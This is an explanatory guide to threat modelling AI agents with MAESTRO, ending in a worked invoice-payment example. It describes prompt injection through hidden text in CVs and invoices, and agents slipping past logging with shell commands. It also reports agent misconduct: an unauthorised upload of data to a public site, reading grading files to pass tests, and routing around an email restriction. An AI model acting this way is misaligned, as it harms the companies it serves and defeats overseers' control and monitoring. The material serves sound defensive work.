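# Threat modelling for AI agents and runtime oversight with incomplete telemetry

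## What are threat modelling and telemetry, and why do AI agents strain both?

Threat modelling means working out, preferably before a system goes into use, how it could fail and how somebody could abuse it. Telemetry is the stream of records a running system produces about what it is doing. Engineers use threat modelling to decide what to guard against, and telemetry to find out what happened. They developed both practices for conventional software, which follows steps a programmer wrote beforehand. An AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, so it is harder to list what could go wrong and harder to trust that the logs cover everything the agent did.

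### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and carries out actions until it finishes a task. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, often called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. The harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

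Anthropic's documentation for its agent-building kit walks through the loop using one request, to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts.

1. The model asks to run the test suite. The harness runs it and returns three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests, and gets the contents of both.
3. The model asks for an edit to auth.ts and then for another run of the tests, which now all pass.
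4. The model asks for no tool and reports that it has fixed the bug. The loop ends.

Nobody told the agent to take those steps in that order. If the first test run had produced a different error, the agent would probably have opened different files.

Real agents also receive instructions from several parties at once. Codex labels each piece of the prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of weight). Most agents also have memory. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, separates short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which the agent keeps in outside storage and can consult weeks later. Short-term memory has a size limit. When a session nears it, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, and the documentation warns that specific instructions from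 early in the conversation may be lost.

An agent can also hand part of a job to another agent. In Anthropic's design, the helper returns only its final response, so the main agent never receives the details of how the helper produced it.

### Threat modelling in four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the practice as analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to highlight security and privacy concerns. Most modern versions are built around four questions, whose wording the security consultant Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is phrased as it is.

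The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the system. Many people change the question to "What are we building?", but Shostack objects because that wording suggests a team must analyse the entire system every time, including parts that nobody plans to change. "What can go wrong?" leaves out the word "threat" so that people outside the security team can answer without debating terminology.

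A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, removing it by redesign, accepting it, or transferring it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" was at first a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It now also covers results over time, such as whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before. The Manifesto requires only a "good enough" job. Shostack accepts that this helps beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

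People usually describe the system with a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's training page *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five components: processes, which transform data; data stores, which hold it; external entities, which are outside the team's control; data flows, the arrows between these; and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. The diagrams date from the 1970s, and trust boundaries were a later addition that the Shostack + Friends Blog calls critical.

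Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. Suppliers email invoices to a mailbox, and the agent reads them, compares each with the company's purchase ledger and instructs the bank to pay. The suppliers and the bank are external entities, the agent is a process, and the ledger and the agent's long-term memory are data stores. A trust boundary runs between the mailbox and the agent because anyone can send an email and the agent can spend money. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that such crossings get so much attention because calls across a boundary often need a check on who is making them and whether they have permission, and the receiving side may have to validate or block the data.

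Boundaries are easy to draw in the wrong place. Codex, for example, has a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A diagram with a single box marked "tools" would hide that difference.

### Prompt injection

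The best-known threat to agents is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and if the model complies, it has treated data in the CV as a command.

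Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because a model processes everything in its prompt the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The role labels in Codex's prompts indicate which text should take priority, but the model itself has to apply them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to put hard limits on what the surrounding system can do.

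The defences have still improved. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing and describes several layers of protection, including training models to recognise injected instructions and asking the user to confirm important actions. The software developer Simon Willison has written that such training does seem to make the attacks much harder to carry out. Willison (2026) still would not recommend an agent for any job where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because even after 6,000 failed attempts, a cleverer one might succeed. Paying invoices seems to be such a job.

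### Three kinds of record

Once an agent is running, somebody has to be able to check what it does. There are broadly three places to look.

Application telemetry consists of the prompts, responses, tool calls and memory reads that the agent's own software records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which five cooperating agents log their model calls and tool calls using OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard. Under the standard's conventions for AI, each call becomes a "span", or timed step, and the spans of a run make up its trace. An engineer can use the trace to find which model call or tool call produced a wrong answer. Even in this system, each agent keeps a separate log, so an engineer has to join the logs afterwards to follow one request across several agents. Commercial products such as LangSmith and Phoenix also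 concentrate on what the application reports, according to *ExecWeave* (2026), a paper on tracing agents.

Operating-system events come from a lower level. To open a file, start another program or connect to the network, a program has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. Monitoring tools can record these requests without the program's help, but the records don't show why the program made them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that at this level an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

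Network and service logs come from the systems an agent connects to and those that carry its traffic. A gateway, which is a server that the agent's traffic must pass through, can record the time and destination of each connection. The bank keeps its own list of payment orders. These records can exist even if the agent's own machine keeps no logs, but they cover only what leaves the machine, and encryption often hides the contents from the systems in between.

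*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for monitoring agents, gives an example that separates the three well. An agent runs a helper script, which reads the user's private login keys and uploads them to an outside host.

| Record | What produces it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Application telemetry | The agent's own software | One command that started the script, plus whatever output the script returned |
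| Operating-system events | The machine the agent runs on | The script starting, the key files opening, a connection to the outside host |
| Network or service logs | A gateway or the receiving service | A connection and its time; the keys themselves only if the logging server can read the traffic |

### Where agents strain both practices

A conventional payments program calls the same services in the same order every time, and an analyst can read the code to see what they are. An agent's model chooses the actions, their order and their number at run time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and notes that the same agent can take different routes through the same task on different days. This matters because the harm often lies in the sequence. Reading a customer database is fine, and so is sending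 an email, but an email sent outside the company just after the database read may be a leak. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its argument on this point follows fairly directly from how the agent loop works. A data-flow diagram can still show which tools an agent is able to reach, but not the order in which the agent will use them.

A bad sequence can also occur without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026. An agent had already retrieved the correct data and stored it locally. It then uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A threat model that listed only hostile outsiders would have missed this.

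Natural language causes a different difficulty. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* observes that AI systems can interpret ordinary language as "executable intent", which blurs the boundary between data paths and control paths. A diagram of the invoice agent shows invoices arriving from the mailbox, but commands may arrive the same way. An analyst therefore has to treat the mailbox, and every web page, tool output and message from another agent that ends up in the prompt, as a possible way to steer the system.

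Memory can delay the effects of an attack or error. OWASP describes an attacker who repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent stores in memory that chartered flights are free and starts booking them without payment. The trace of such a booking may look normal because the memory was corrupted in earlier conversations. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives an example with a shorter delay and no attacker, in which an out-of-date memory record at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. It adds that the standard spans do not capture how up to date a memory was.

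The same paper notes that conventional monitoring counts a web service as healthy when it returns the status code for success. That code is no evidence that an agent did its work correctly. Outcome tests are better, but they also miss problems. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 77 benchmark tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent read the grading files in 7% of cases. To catch such behaviour, an overseer needs what *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls decision lineage, a record of what the agent observed, which action it proposed, what the policy check decided, which tool ran and what the result was.

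Application telemetry can supply much of that record until the agent starts another program. Zheng and colleagues warn that a single shell command can bypass logging built into the agent's software. Developers can usually tell from a conventional program's code which other programs it will start, but an agent may write a script and run it moments later. Kaptein and colleagues imagine an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool that the company controls. They considered this an emerging concern in March 2026, because most agents then deployed in companies could not run code freely. Coding agents such as Codex, however, routinely run shell commands.

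This leaves two problems. The first is finding the threats to a system whose behaviour nobody can write down in advance. Security practitioners have developed layered frameworks for this, chiefly MAESTRO, which examine an agent's architecture one layer at a time. The second is overseeing a running agent when its application records are partial or absent, either because nobody set up the logging or because somebody tampered with it. The company with the invoice agent has to recognise beforehand that an email could redirect a payment to a stranger's account, and then be able to tell, from whatever records it has, whether that has just happened.

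## How does MAESTRO find threats layer by layer?

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a threat-modelling method for AI agents. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, the data and the machines everything runs on. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that pass from one layer to another. Ken Huang, a security author and consultant, published it in February 2025 on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for the cloud industry.

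*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) presents MAESTRO as an extension of older methods, which in Huang's view neglect autonomy, attacks on machine learning and interactions between agents. Most of the article lists fifty threats across the seven layers, five types of threat that cross layers, and eight common agent designs with a sample attack on each.

### The seven layers

Layer 1 is the foundation model, the trained model at the core of the agent. Most of its threats are known from machine-learning research. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make the model produce a wrong output. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, and the model behaves normally until that trigger appears in its input. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which might reveal that someone was once a patient at a particular hospital.

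Layer 2, data operations, covers the systems the agent uses to look things up. These include ordinary databases, vector stores (which search by similarity of meaning), and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipelines, which fetch relevant documents and add them to the prompt. An attacker might steal or alter the stored data, or insert malicious content into the retrieval pipeline.

Layer 3 covers agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. The harness that runs the agent's loop belongs here. Huang's list of threats includes malicious code in a library the framework depends on, inputs that exploit weak checking to run an attacker's code, and agents designed to get around the framework's controls.

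The threats in layer 4, deployment and infrastructure, are the most conventional, and very few are specific to AI. Agents often run in containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. An attacker can plant code in the template for a container, break into Kubernetes (software that starts and manages containers), or tamper with the scripts that set up cloud servers. A company that already secures its cloud servers probably has many of the defences.

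Layer 5, evaluation and observability, consists of the tests and monitoring tools that people use to check on the agent. Huang treats these as targets too. Attackers can feed false data into the monitoring system to hide an incident, plant code in the monitoring tool, or rig benchmarks to make an agent look good. Logs can also leak sensitive data. A full trace of the invoice agent introduced earlier would probably contain suppliers' bank details, which anyone with access to the trace could read. An overseer who relies on this layer has to consider both what the records contain and who could have altered them.

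Huang calls layer 6, security and compliance, "vertical" because it cuts across all the others. Access controls and legal duties apply to the data, the framework and the servers. The list of threats is much narrower, since all seven entries concern AI agents that do security work. For example, an attacker might poison the data that a security agent learns from, or steal a copy of its model to find ways past it. Nothing in the list applies to a company with no AI security tools, although such a company still has to protect passwords and comply with regulations.

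Layer 7 is the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, business applications and one another. Its list of thirteen threats is the longest of any layer. An attacker can impersonate a trusted agent, manipulate an agent into misusing its tools, change an agent's goals, or insert a malicious agent into a registry (a directory of available agents). Some threats, such as fake reviews, make sense only in a marketplace with many agents. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, a page from an open playbook for applying the method, argues that this layer applies even to a lone agent, because it still calls outside services and takes input from people. The analyst should therefore examine those connections, but can skip the threats about agents trusting other agents.

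### Threats that cross layers

Huang's main example of a cross-layer threat runs through three layers.

1. An attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure (layer 4) and gains access to a running agent.
2. The attacker uses that access to put malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2).
3. The next update to the model draws on that data, which corrupts the foundation model (layer 1).

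An analyst who examined only layer 1 would list poisoned training data as a threat and might recommend screening the data. Screening could help, but the attacker would still be inside the container and could try something else. An analyst who examined only layer 4 would see a server break-in and might not think to check the model.

The last step requires somebody to train the model on data from the agent's store, a condition Huang doesn't state. Many companies rent a model from a provider and never retrain it. For them the chain would stop at layer 2, though the corrupted records could still reach the model through the prompt whenever the agent looked something up.

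The article also names five general types of cross-layer threat. In a supply-chain attack, a compromised component such as a software library harms the layers that depend on it. Lateral movement means using access to one layer to break into another, and privilege escalation means gaining permissions in one layer and using them in others. Data leakage exposes one layer's sensitive data through another layer. Huang's fifth type, the "goal misalignment cascade", is more specific to agents. One agent's goals go wrong, perhaps because of poisoned data, and the fault spreads to the agents it deals with. *Threat modeling for agentic systems* (2025), from the analytics software company SAS, suggests that this may be a subset of what OWASP calls "cascading trust failure", since the fault can spread only if the agents trust each other.

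Prompt injection doesn't appear in any of the seven layer lists or among the five cross-layer types. Huang mentions it only near the end of the article, as the threat to a conversational agent that accepts almost any input. Some entries are similar, such as adversarial examples in layer 1 and goal manipulation in layer 7, but a reader who worked only from the layer lists could still miss prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents.

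Later users of the framework have filled the gap themselves. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) matches each main part of a web-browsing agent to a layer. It treats prompt injection as a cross-layer threat because the agent takes in untrusted text at nearly every step. According to the paper, the damage can end in layer 7, when the corrupted agent passes false information or tasks to other agents.

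### The six steps

Huang gives the procedure in six steps.

1. Break the system down into components according to the seven layers, and define what the agents can do, what their goals are and how they interact.
2. Go through each layer's list of threats and adapt the entries to the system.
3. Examine the interactions between layers and work out how a weakness in one could affect the others.
4. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, and rank them.
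5. Plan mitigations for the threats that rank highest.
6. Put the mitigations in place, keep watching for new threats, and update the threat model as the system changes.

*AAGATE* (2025), a paper on a platform for governing AI agents, applies the first step to the platform itself. It places the local server that runs the platform's language model in layer 1 because this is the core reasoning engine, and it lists the risks to expect there, such as hallucination and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. Doing this for every component gives the analyst an inventory to work through in the second step.

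The later steps are less detailed. Huang tells readers to rank threats with a risk matrix but doesn't supply one, so each team has to choose its own scale. The article recommends general mitigations, such as defence in depth (several independent protections, so that the system stays protected if one fails) and red teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses), but doesn't match them to the fifty threats.

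The steps cover most of Shostack's four questions. Decomposition describes what the team is working on, the next three steps cover what can go wrong, and mitigation planning covers what to do about it. The steps give the least attention to "Did we do a good job?" The sixth has the team watch for new threats, but no step has them check whether the original analysis missed any.

The six steps also omit trust boundaries. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, another page of the playbook, expands the procedure to ten phases and puts trust boundaries and data flows back in. This seems to be an improvement, because an analyst who knows that the invoice agent's mailbox is in layer 7 and its ledger in layer 2 still doesn't know which of them a stranger can write to.

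A year after the first article, Leath and Huang (2026) complained in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers were already running agents in production while the threat models lagged behind. They regarded MAESTRO as a conceptual framework, which teams still had to build into the automated pipeline that tests and releases their software.

### What OWASP added

Less than three months after Huang's article, OWASP used the layers in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). The guide applies OWASP's existing catalogue of agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. The catalogue names kinds of threat, and analysts use the layers to decide where in the system to look for them.

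The original catalogue had fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15, beginning with memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise. The layer-by-layer analysis added thirty-two more, T16 to T47, according to the playbook's *Threat Taxonomy*. T26, for instance, is model instability, which the blogger ogwilliam summarises as erratic behaviour, especially in fast-changing settings such as blockchains.

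The playbook, which is based on the OWASP guide, also lists four properties of agents that are not threats themselves but make threats worse at every layer. *Agentic Risk Factors* names them as non-determinism, autonomy, agent identity and communication between agents. Non-determinism means that a model can respond differently to identical inputs, so an attack that fails in one test may succeed in the next. Autonomy means that nobody approves each step, so an error has longer to spread. An analyst can take a threat from any layer and ask how much each property worsens it.

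The guide's worked examples are probably its most useful addition for a beginner. *Case Studies* describes three: an agent that handles expense claims, the ElizaOS framework for autonomous agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The expense example closely resembles the invoice agent, with a single agent, a document store, some tools and a human reviewer. All three are plausible scenarios built from common designs and known attack patterns rather than from real incidents. They show how to apply the method, but not which threats occur in practice.

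Adding agents makes the third of Huang's steps much harder. The playbook's *Overview* warns that the number of ways to attack a multi-agent system grows combinatorially with the number of components. Ten components form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. The *Overview* also warns that tracing which agent contributed which piece of reasoning to a decision becomes extremely difficult. It describes MAESTRO as overkill for a single call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

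Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe failures that the catalogue's forty-seven entries model poorly or not at all. Reasoning can break down between an agent that plans and an agent that carries out the plan, and agents can overfit to the metric people judge them by. The paper also lists unsafe escalation as agents delegate work, and covert coordination that emerges between agents. Several of these failures could happen without an attacker or a faulty component, which makes them hard to find by inspecting components one layer at a time.

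### What layers are good for, and where they blur

By working through the layers, an analyst examines parts of the system they might otherwise miss. Most people modelling the invoice agent would think of forged emails, but attacks on the monitoring system are easier to forget, and layer 5 lists several. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype agent for monitoring computer networks and analysed it with MAESTRO. They argue that the layers also help a team to locate a weakness and fix it in one layer without rebuilding the rest.

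That works when a threat has an obvious home. Many do not, and Huang's own lists file similar threats in several places.

| Threat | Where the 2025 article lists it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Layers 1, 2, 5 and 6 |
| Denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working) | Layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Model theft | Layers 1, 2 and 6 |
| Backdoors | Layers 1 and 3 |
| Supply-chain attacks | Layer 3 and the cross-layer types |
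| Lateral movement | Layer 4 and the cross-layer types |

Some of the repetition is harmless, because overloading a database and overloading a monitoring server are different attacks with different remedies. The repetition of model theft and poisoned training data is harder to justify. Layers 1 and 2 both describe an attacker who copies the model by sending it queries, and they give nearly the same description of poisoned training data.

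It can be unclear which MAESTRO layer a threat belongs in. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses MAESTRO but needed its own rules for choosing layers. It assigns a threat to layer 1 only if the threat depends on how the foundation model behaves. An attack through poisoned context goes there because it exploits the model's response, but another team could just as reasonably put it in layer 2, where the poisoned data may be stored. A threat that changes a tool's description could go in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on which object the attacker changes.

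Others have run into the same difficulty. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling*, by IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, places one language-model component in four layers. Zambare and colleagues label one of their threats "Memory + Coordination", neither of which is a MAESTRO layer. ogwilliam lists memory poisoning under the foundation model, although an agent's long-term memory is normally stored outside the model. This may be partly because the *Threat Taxonomy* entry for memory poisoning covers both an agent's memory and its training data.

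If the aim is only to find threats, it makes little difference whether an analyst files a forged invoice under layer 2 or layer 7, so long as it is on the list. The choice matters more if a company assigns each layer to a different team, because each team may assume that the threat belongs to another. Counts per layer are also unreliable, because two analysts could find the same threats and report quite different totals for layer 3.

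The playbook handles this sensibly. It gives each component one primary layer, but its *Templates* page lets an analyst record several layers for a threat and mark it as cross-layer. Huang (2026) now does much the same in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, a guide to building agents securely, which tags threats with the layers they involve. Of the eleven threats it lists under autonomy and identity, nine have two layers or a "cross-layer" label. This is more accurate than assigning every threat to a single layer. But if nearly every threat spans layers, most of the effort should go into step three rather than into examining each layer separately, and step three is where the original article gives the least guidance.

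Schneider, a security practitioner, reverses this order in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, starting with attack scenarios and then using the MAESTRO layers to check which components the scenarios have covered. Schneider divides the agent loop into five zones where attacks enter and spread, and works through scenarios in those zones. The first zone covers everything that feeds text into the agent, including emails, retrieved documents and tool descriptions. MAESTRO works well as a checklist, and ambiguity about a threat's layer does no harm here because the analyst has already found the threat.

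### Categories and mechanisms

A long list of threats can be less informative than it looks. Huang's 2025 entry for tool misuse covers agents being manipulated into using their tools in unintended ways. This is only a category, and a team can't test for it or block it without knowing who manipulates the agent, what access they need and what the agent does next. "Horizontal/Vertical Solution Vulnerabilities" is vaguer still, meaning roughly that products for particular industries or business functions may have weaknesses of their own. "Lack of explainability" is a system property that makes failures hard to investigate, and is hardly a threat.

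The infrastructure entries come closer to describing a mechanism. For example, the entry on tampering with the scripts that set up cloud servers identifies what the attacker changes and what follows. The difference is probably due to the security industry having decades of experience with attacks on servers and only a few years with attacks on agents.

In the second step, Huang does tell analysts to adapt the listed threats to their own system, so the lists are meant as a starting point. The playbook makes this harder to skip because its threat card has fields for the attack route, what the attacker needs, the impact and the mitigations. *Beyond the Mandate* adds similar detail by describing each threat in terms of the actor, the surface the actor works on, and the actor's capability and goal.

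Huang's 2026 article is also much more concrete than the original. One of its threats is "autonomy shopping", which it assigns to layers 3 and 7. In this threat, an agent that is not allowed to send email outside the company uses a permitted tool to trigger another service, which sends the email. The remedy follows directly from this description. The rule should forbid sending external email by any route, not just through the email tool. The label "tool misuse" would also cover this case, but it isn't specific enough to derive that rule from.

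### Version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance released a second version for open peer review on 22 June 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) replaces the seven layers with ten, in three domains. It takes the new structure from a reference architecture for agents that the alliance published the same day. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) gives the domains as follows:

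- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1–3)
- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4–7)
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8–10)

The alliance's public summaries name the domains but not the ten layers within them. The layers can't be inferred from the domain titles, because the second domain has four layers but only three nouns in its title, and the third has three layers but only two nouns.

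Version 2 moves infrastructure from layer 4 to the bottom domain, alongside intelligence and knowledge, which seem to correspond to the old model and data layers. Most of the second domain probably comes from the old agent framework and ecosystem layers. The biggest change is to oversight. Version 1 gave monitoring its own layer and scattered identity threats across other layers, whereas in version 2 governance, safety, monitoring and identity management all span the whole system.

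The alliance's main reason is that agents now act directly on live business systems. It compares a compromised agent to an insider who has valid credentials and works at machine speed. Such an agent may not need to break through any layer, because the company has already given it access to several, so checking identity and monitoring behaviour everywhere is a reasonable response. The alliance also wants designers to build security in from the start.

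It calls the machinery for doing this a control plane, meaning the parts of a system that people use to manage it, as opposed to the parts that do the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes it as a collection of controls across all ten layers that let an agent's owner keep authority over the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* had used MAESTRO to identify what could go wrong and a separate set of rules to keep control. Version 2 seems to cover both.

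Treating monitoring as cross-cutting suits agents because their records come from several parts of the system. But the new structure may not make threats easier to classify. An analyst looking for cross-layer threats would have to check 45 pairs of layers instead of 21, because there are now ten layers rather than seven. Governance also still has its own numbered layers even though it cuts across the others, which made the old layer 6 awkward.

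Anyone who adopts version 2 will need to relabel their existing threat models. Adoption was still incomplete in August 2026, when *Beyond the Mandate* appeared using the original seven layers.

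## What does a layered threat model of one agent look like?

Suppose the company bought its invoice agent from a vendor, which runs it on the vendor's servers. The agent looks up each supplier in the company's database and keeps notes in long-term memory for later runs. It can pay invoices of up to $10,000 without approval, and larger ones go to the finance team. The company and the scores below are imaginary, but researchers have described attacks much like each of the four threats.

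The example is small. The *Quickstart* page of the MAESTRO playbook, which also uses invoice processing as an illustration, describes a half-hour version of the method that should yield ten to fifteen threats. Real systems also have more parts. When Leath and Huang ran an automated scanner on the code of a typical agent with five tools, it found 24 assets, such as databases and passwords, and 169 data flows between them.

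### The parts and their layers

The table uses the seven layers of the 2025 version.

| Layer | Parts of the invoice system |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The language model, which the vendor rents and nobody retrains |
| 2. Data operations | The supplier database, the agent's saved notes, the text extracted from invoices |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness, its prompt, and the tools for searching, saving notes and paying |
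| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The vendor's servers and containers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Traces of the agent's runs, the payment log |
| 6. Security and compliance | The payment credential, access rights, the $10,000 limit |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The mailbox, the suppliers, the bank, the finance team |

The payment credential belongs in layer 6, but the agent needs a copy on the vendor's server (layer 4) to pay. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* notes that such secrets are often stored as plain files inside the agent's container, where a single break-in exposes them all.

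How well the $10,000 limit works also depends on how the vendor built it. If the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, an injected instruction could cause the model to ignore it. A check in the payment software would enforce the limit regardless of the model's output. *Case Studies* recommends enforcing preventive controls outside the model for this reason, and the example assumes the vendor did so.

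### The trust boundaries

The most exposed boundary is still the one between the mailbox and the agent, where a stranger's text goes straight into the model's prompt.

A less obvious boundary separates one run of the agent from the next. When the agent saves a note about a supplier, it may copy text from an email. When a later run reads the note, nothing marks that text as written by a stranger.

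Another boundary separates the vendor from the company. The agent, its memory, its logs and the payment credential are on the vendor's side, while the supplier database and the finance team are on the company's. MAESTRO's template for this step has five trust zones, from the untrusted internet to highly trusted databases, but none for a hosting vendor. An analyst who filled it in mechanically would put the agent in the medium-trust "processing tier" and might not check who else can log in to the server.

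Finally, the agent sends payment orders to the bank. The bank can check that the credential is valid, but it can't tell whether the company owes the money.

### Four threats and their scores

In Huang's fourth step, each team chooses its own scale. A common method is to grade likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them for a score between 1 and 25.

In this example, a likelihood of 1 means that several improbable things would have to go wrong together, and 5 means that the company should expect the event within a year. An impact of 1 is a nuisance, 4 is serious harm that the company can probably repair, and 5 means that a criminal gets money that the company probably can't recover.

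| Threat | Layer where it starts | Likelihood × impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice changes the payee's account | 7 | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| A false note about a supplier persists in memory | 7, then 2 | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| A thief steals the payment credential from the host | 4 | 2 × 5 | 10 |
| Somebody alters the payment log, or it disappears | 5 | 2 × 4 | 8 |

Hidden text gets a 4 for likelihood because the attack requires almost no resources and evidence shows it can work. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on defending against prompt injection, describes a trick that human attackers used repeatedly, which was to add the malicious request at the bottom of an ordinary-looking invoice. On one combination of task and attack, a short invoice for a $50 streaming bill fooled all four models the humans targeted. It also worked in some tests on Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic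 model that often resisted more elaborate prompts claiming authority.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated attack tools against ten real agent applications, including a banking assistant that can make payments. The tools had verified success rates of 21.0% to 25.4%, and together they broke a security rule in 18 of 46 scenarios. The applications may be weaker than this suggests, since a test sometimes fails only because the tool attacked badly. Neither paper measures how often criminals will try the trick on a particular company, so the 4 is partly a guess.

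The false note might read, "This supplier's invoices do not need a matching purchase order." It gets a 3 because the attacker has to make the agent save the text as well as read it. The damage can last, as in OWASP's example of the travel-booking agent, but the impact is 4 rather than 5, assuming staff would find the note and correct most of the payments it affected.

To steal the credential, a thief has to break into the vendor's server or find a copy somewhere else. *Case Studies* describes an expense agent whose credential ended up in a code repository. This attack doesn't involve the model, so training the model to resist injections would not prevent the theft.

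Losing the log costs no money directly, but it makes the other three threats harder to discover. *Case Studies* includes a version in which an attacker deletes only selected entries, so the log still looks complete. A log can also be lost without an attacker, for instance when a disk fills up.

### Following the hidden text through the layers

1. Layer 7: An email arrives with an invoice for $9,400, apparently from a regular supplier. White text on the white page gives a new bank account for all future payments.
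2. Layer 2: Software extracts the text from the file. A person reading the invoice wouldn't see the white text, but after extraction it looks like any other line.
3. Layer 1: The model accepts the new account as the supplier's.
4. Layer 3: The model requests a payment to that account, and the harness runs the payment tool.
5. Layers 4 and 6: The vendor's server sends the order with the company's valid credential. The amount is below $10,000, so nobody has to approve it.
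6. Layer 7: The bank pays.
7. Layer 5: The log shows a successful payment to the supplier. It includes the account number, but nobody compares that with the database.

Every component except the model did its job. A filter for injected instructions would help, but honest suppliers also write to say that their bank details have changed, and a filter strict enough to stop every fake message would also stop some real ones. The chain is easier to break after step 4, when the model has made its mistake but no money has moved.

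### A mitigation for each threat

To guard against the hidden text, the company can run a small payment service on its own side of the boundary with the vendor. The agent sends the service a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, but no bank account. The service takes the account from the supplier database, which the agent can read but not change. If a supplier changes banks, an employee phones a number already on file before updating the record. A false account number in an invoice therefore has no effect on the payment, even if the model treats it as genuine.

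The attacker could still inflate an amount, so the service should also match each invoice to a purchase order. It also needs a daily cap, because the approval limit applies only to single payments, and ten invoices of $9,900 would move $99,000 without reaching it.

To guard against the false note, the vendor can replace free-text notes with a few fixed fields, such as a supplier's usual invoice format, and record where each entry came from. Bank details and payment rules would have no field, so the agent would have to look them up in the database every time.

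The payment service also limits the damage from the stolen credential. If the company keeps the bank credential on its own systems, the vendor's server needs only a credential for the service. A thief who stole it could request payments to known suppliers, but not to the thief's own account. The company should still replace the service credential regularly. Ranking threats one by one can hide that a single design change addresses two of them.

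The company can have the payment service write its own copy of the log to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. An employee can then compare this copy with the bank's list of payments.

### If one likelihood is wrong

If any one of the four likelihoods is off by a single step, the hidden text still ranks first, but the order below it could change. For example, with a likelihood of 3, the hidden text would score 15, still above the false note at 12. With a likelihood of 2, it would score 10, below the false note and level with the stolen credential.

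If the likelihood of the stolen credential were one point higher, at 3, its score would be 3 × 5 = 15 and it would rank above the false note. At 4, it would tie for first place. The company has less basis for this likelihood estimate than for any other, because it can't inspect the vendor's server. It would be sensible to ask the vendor how it stores the credential and who has access before spending money on the second-ranked threat.

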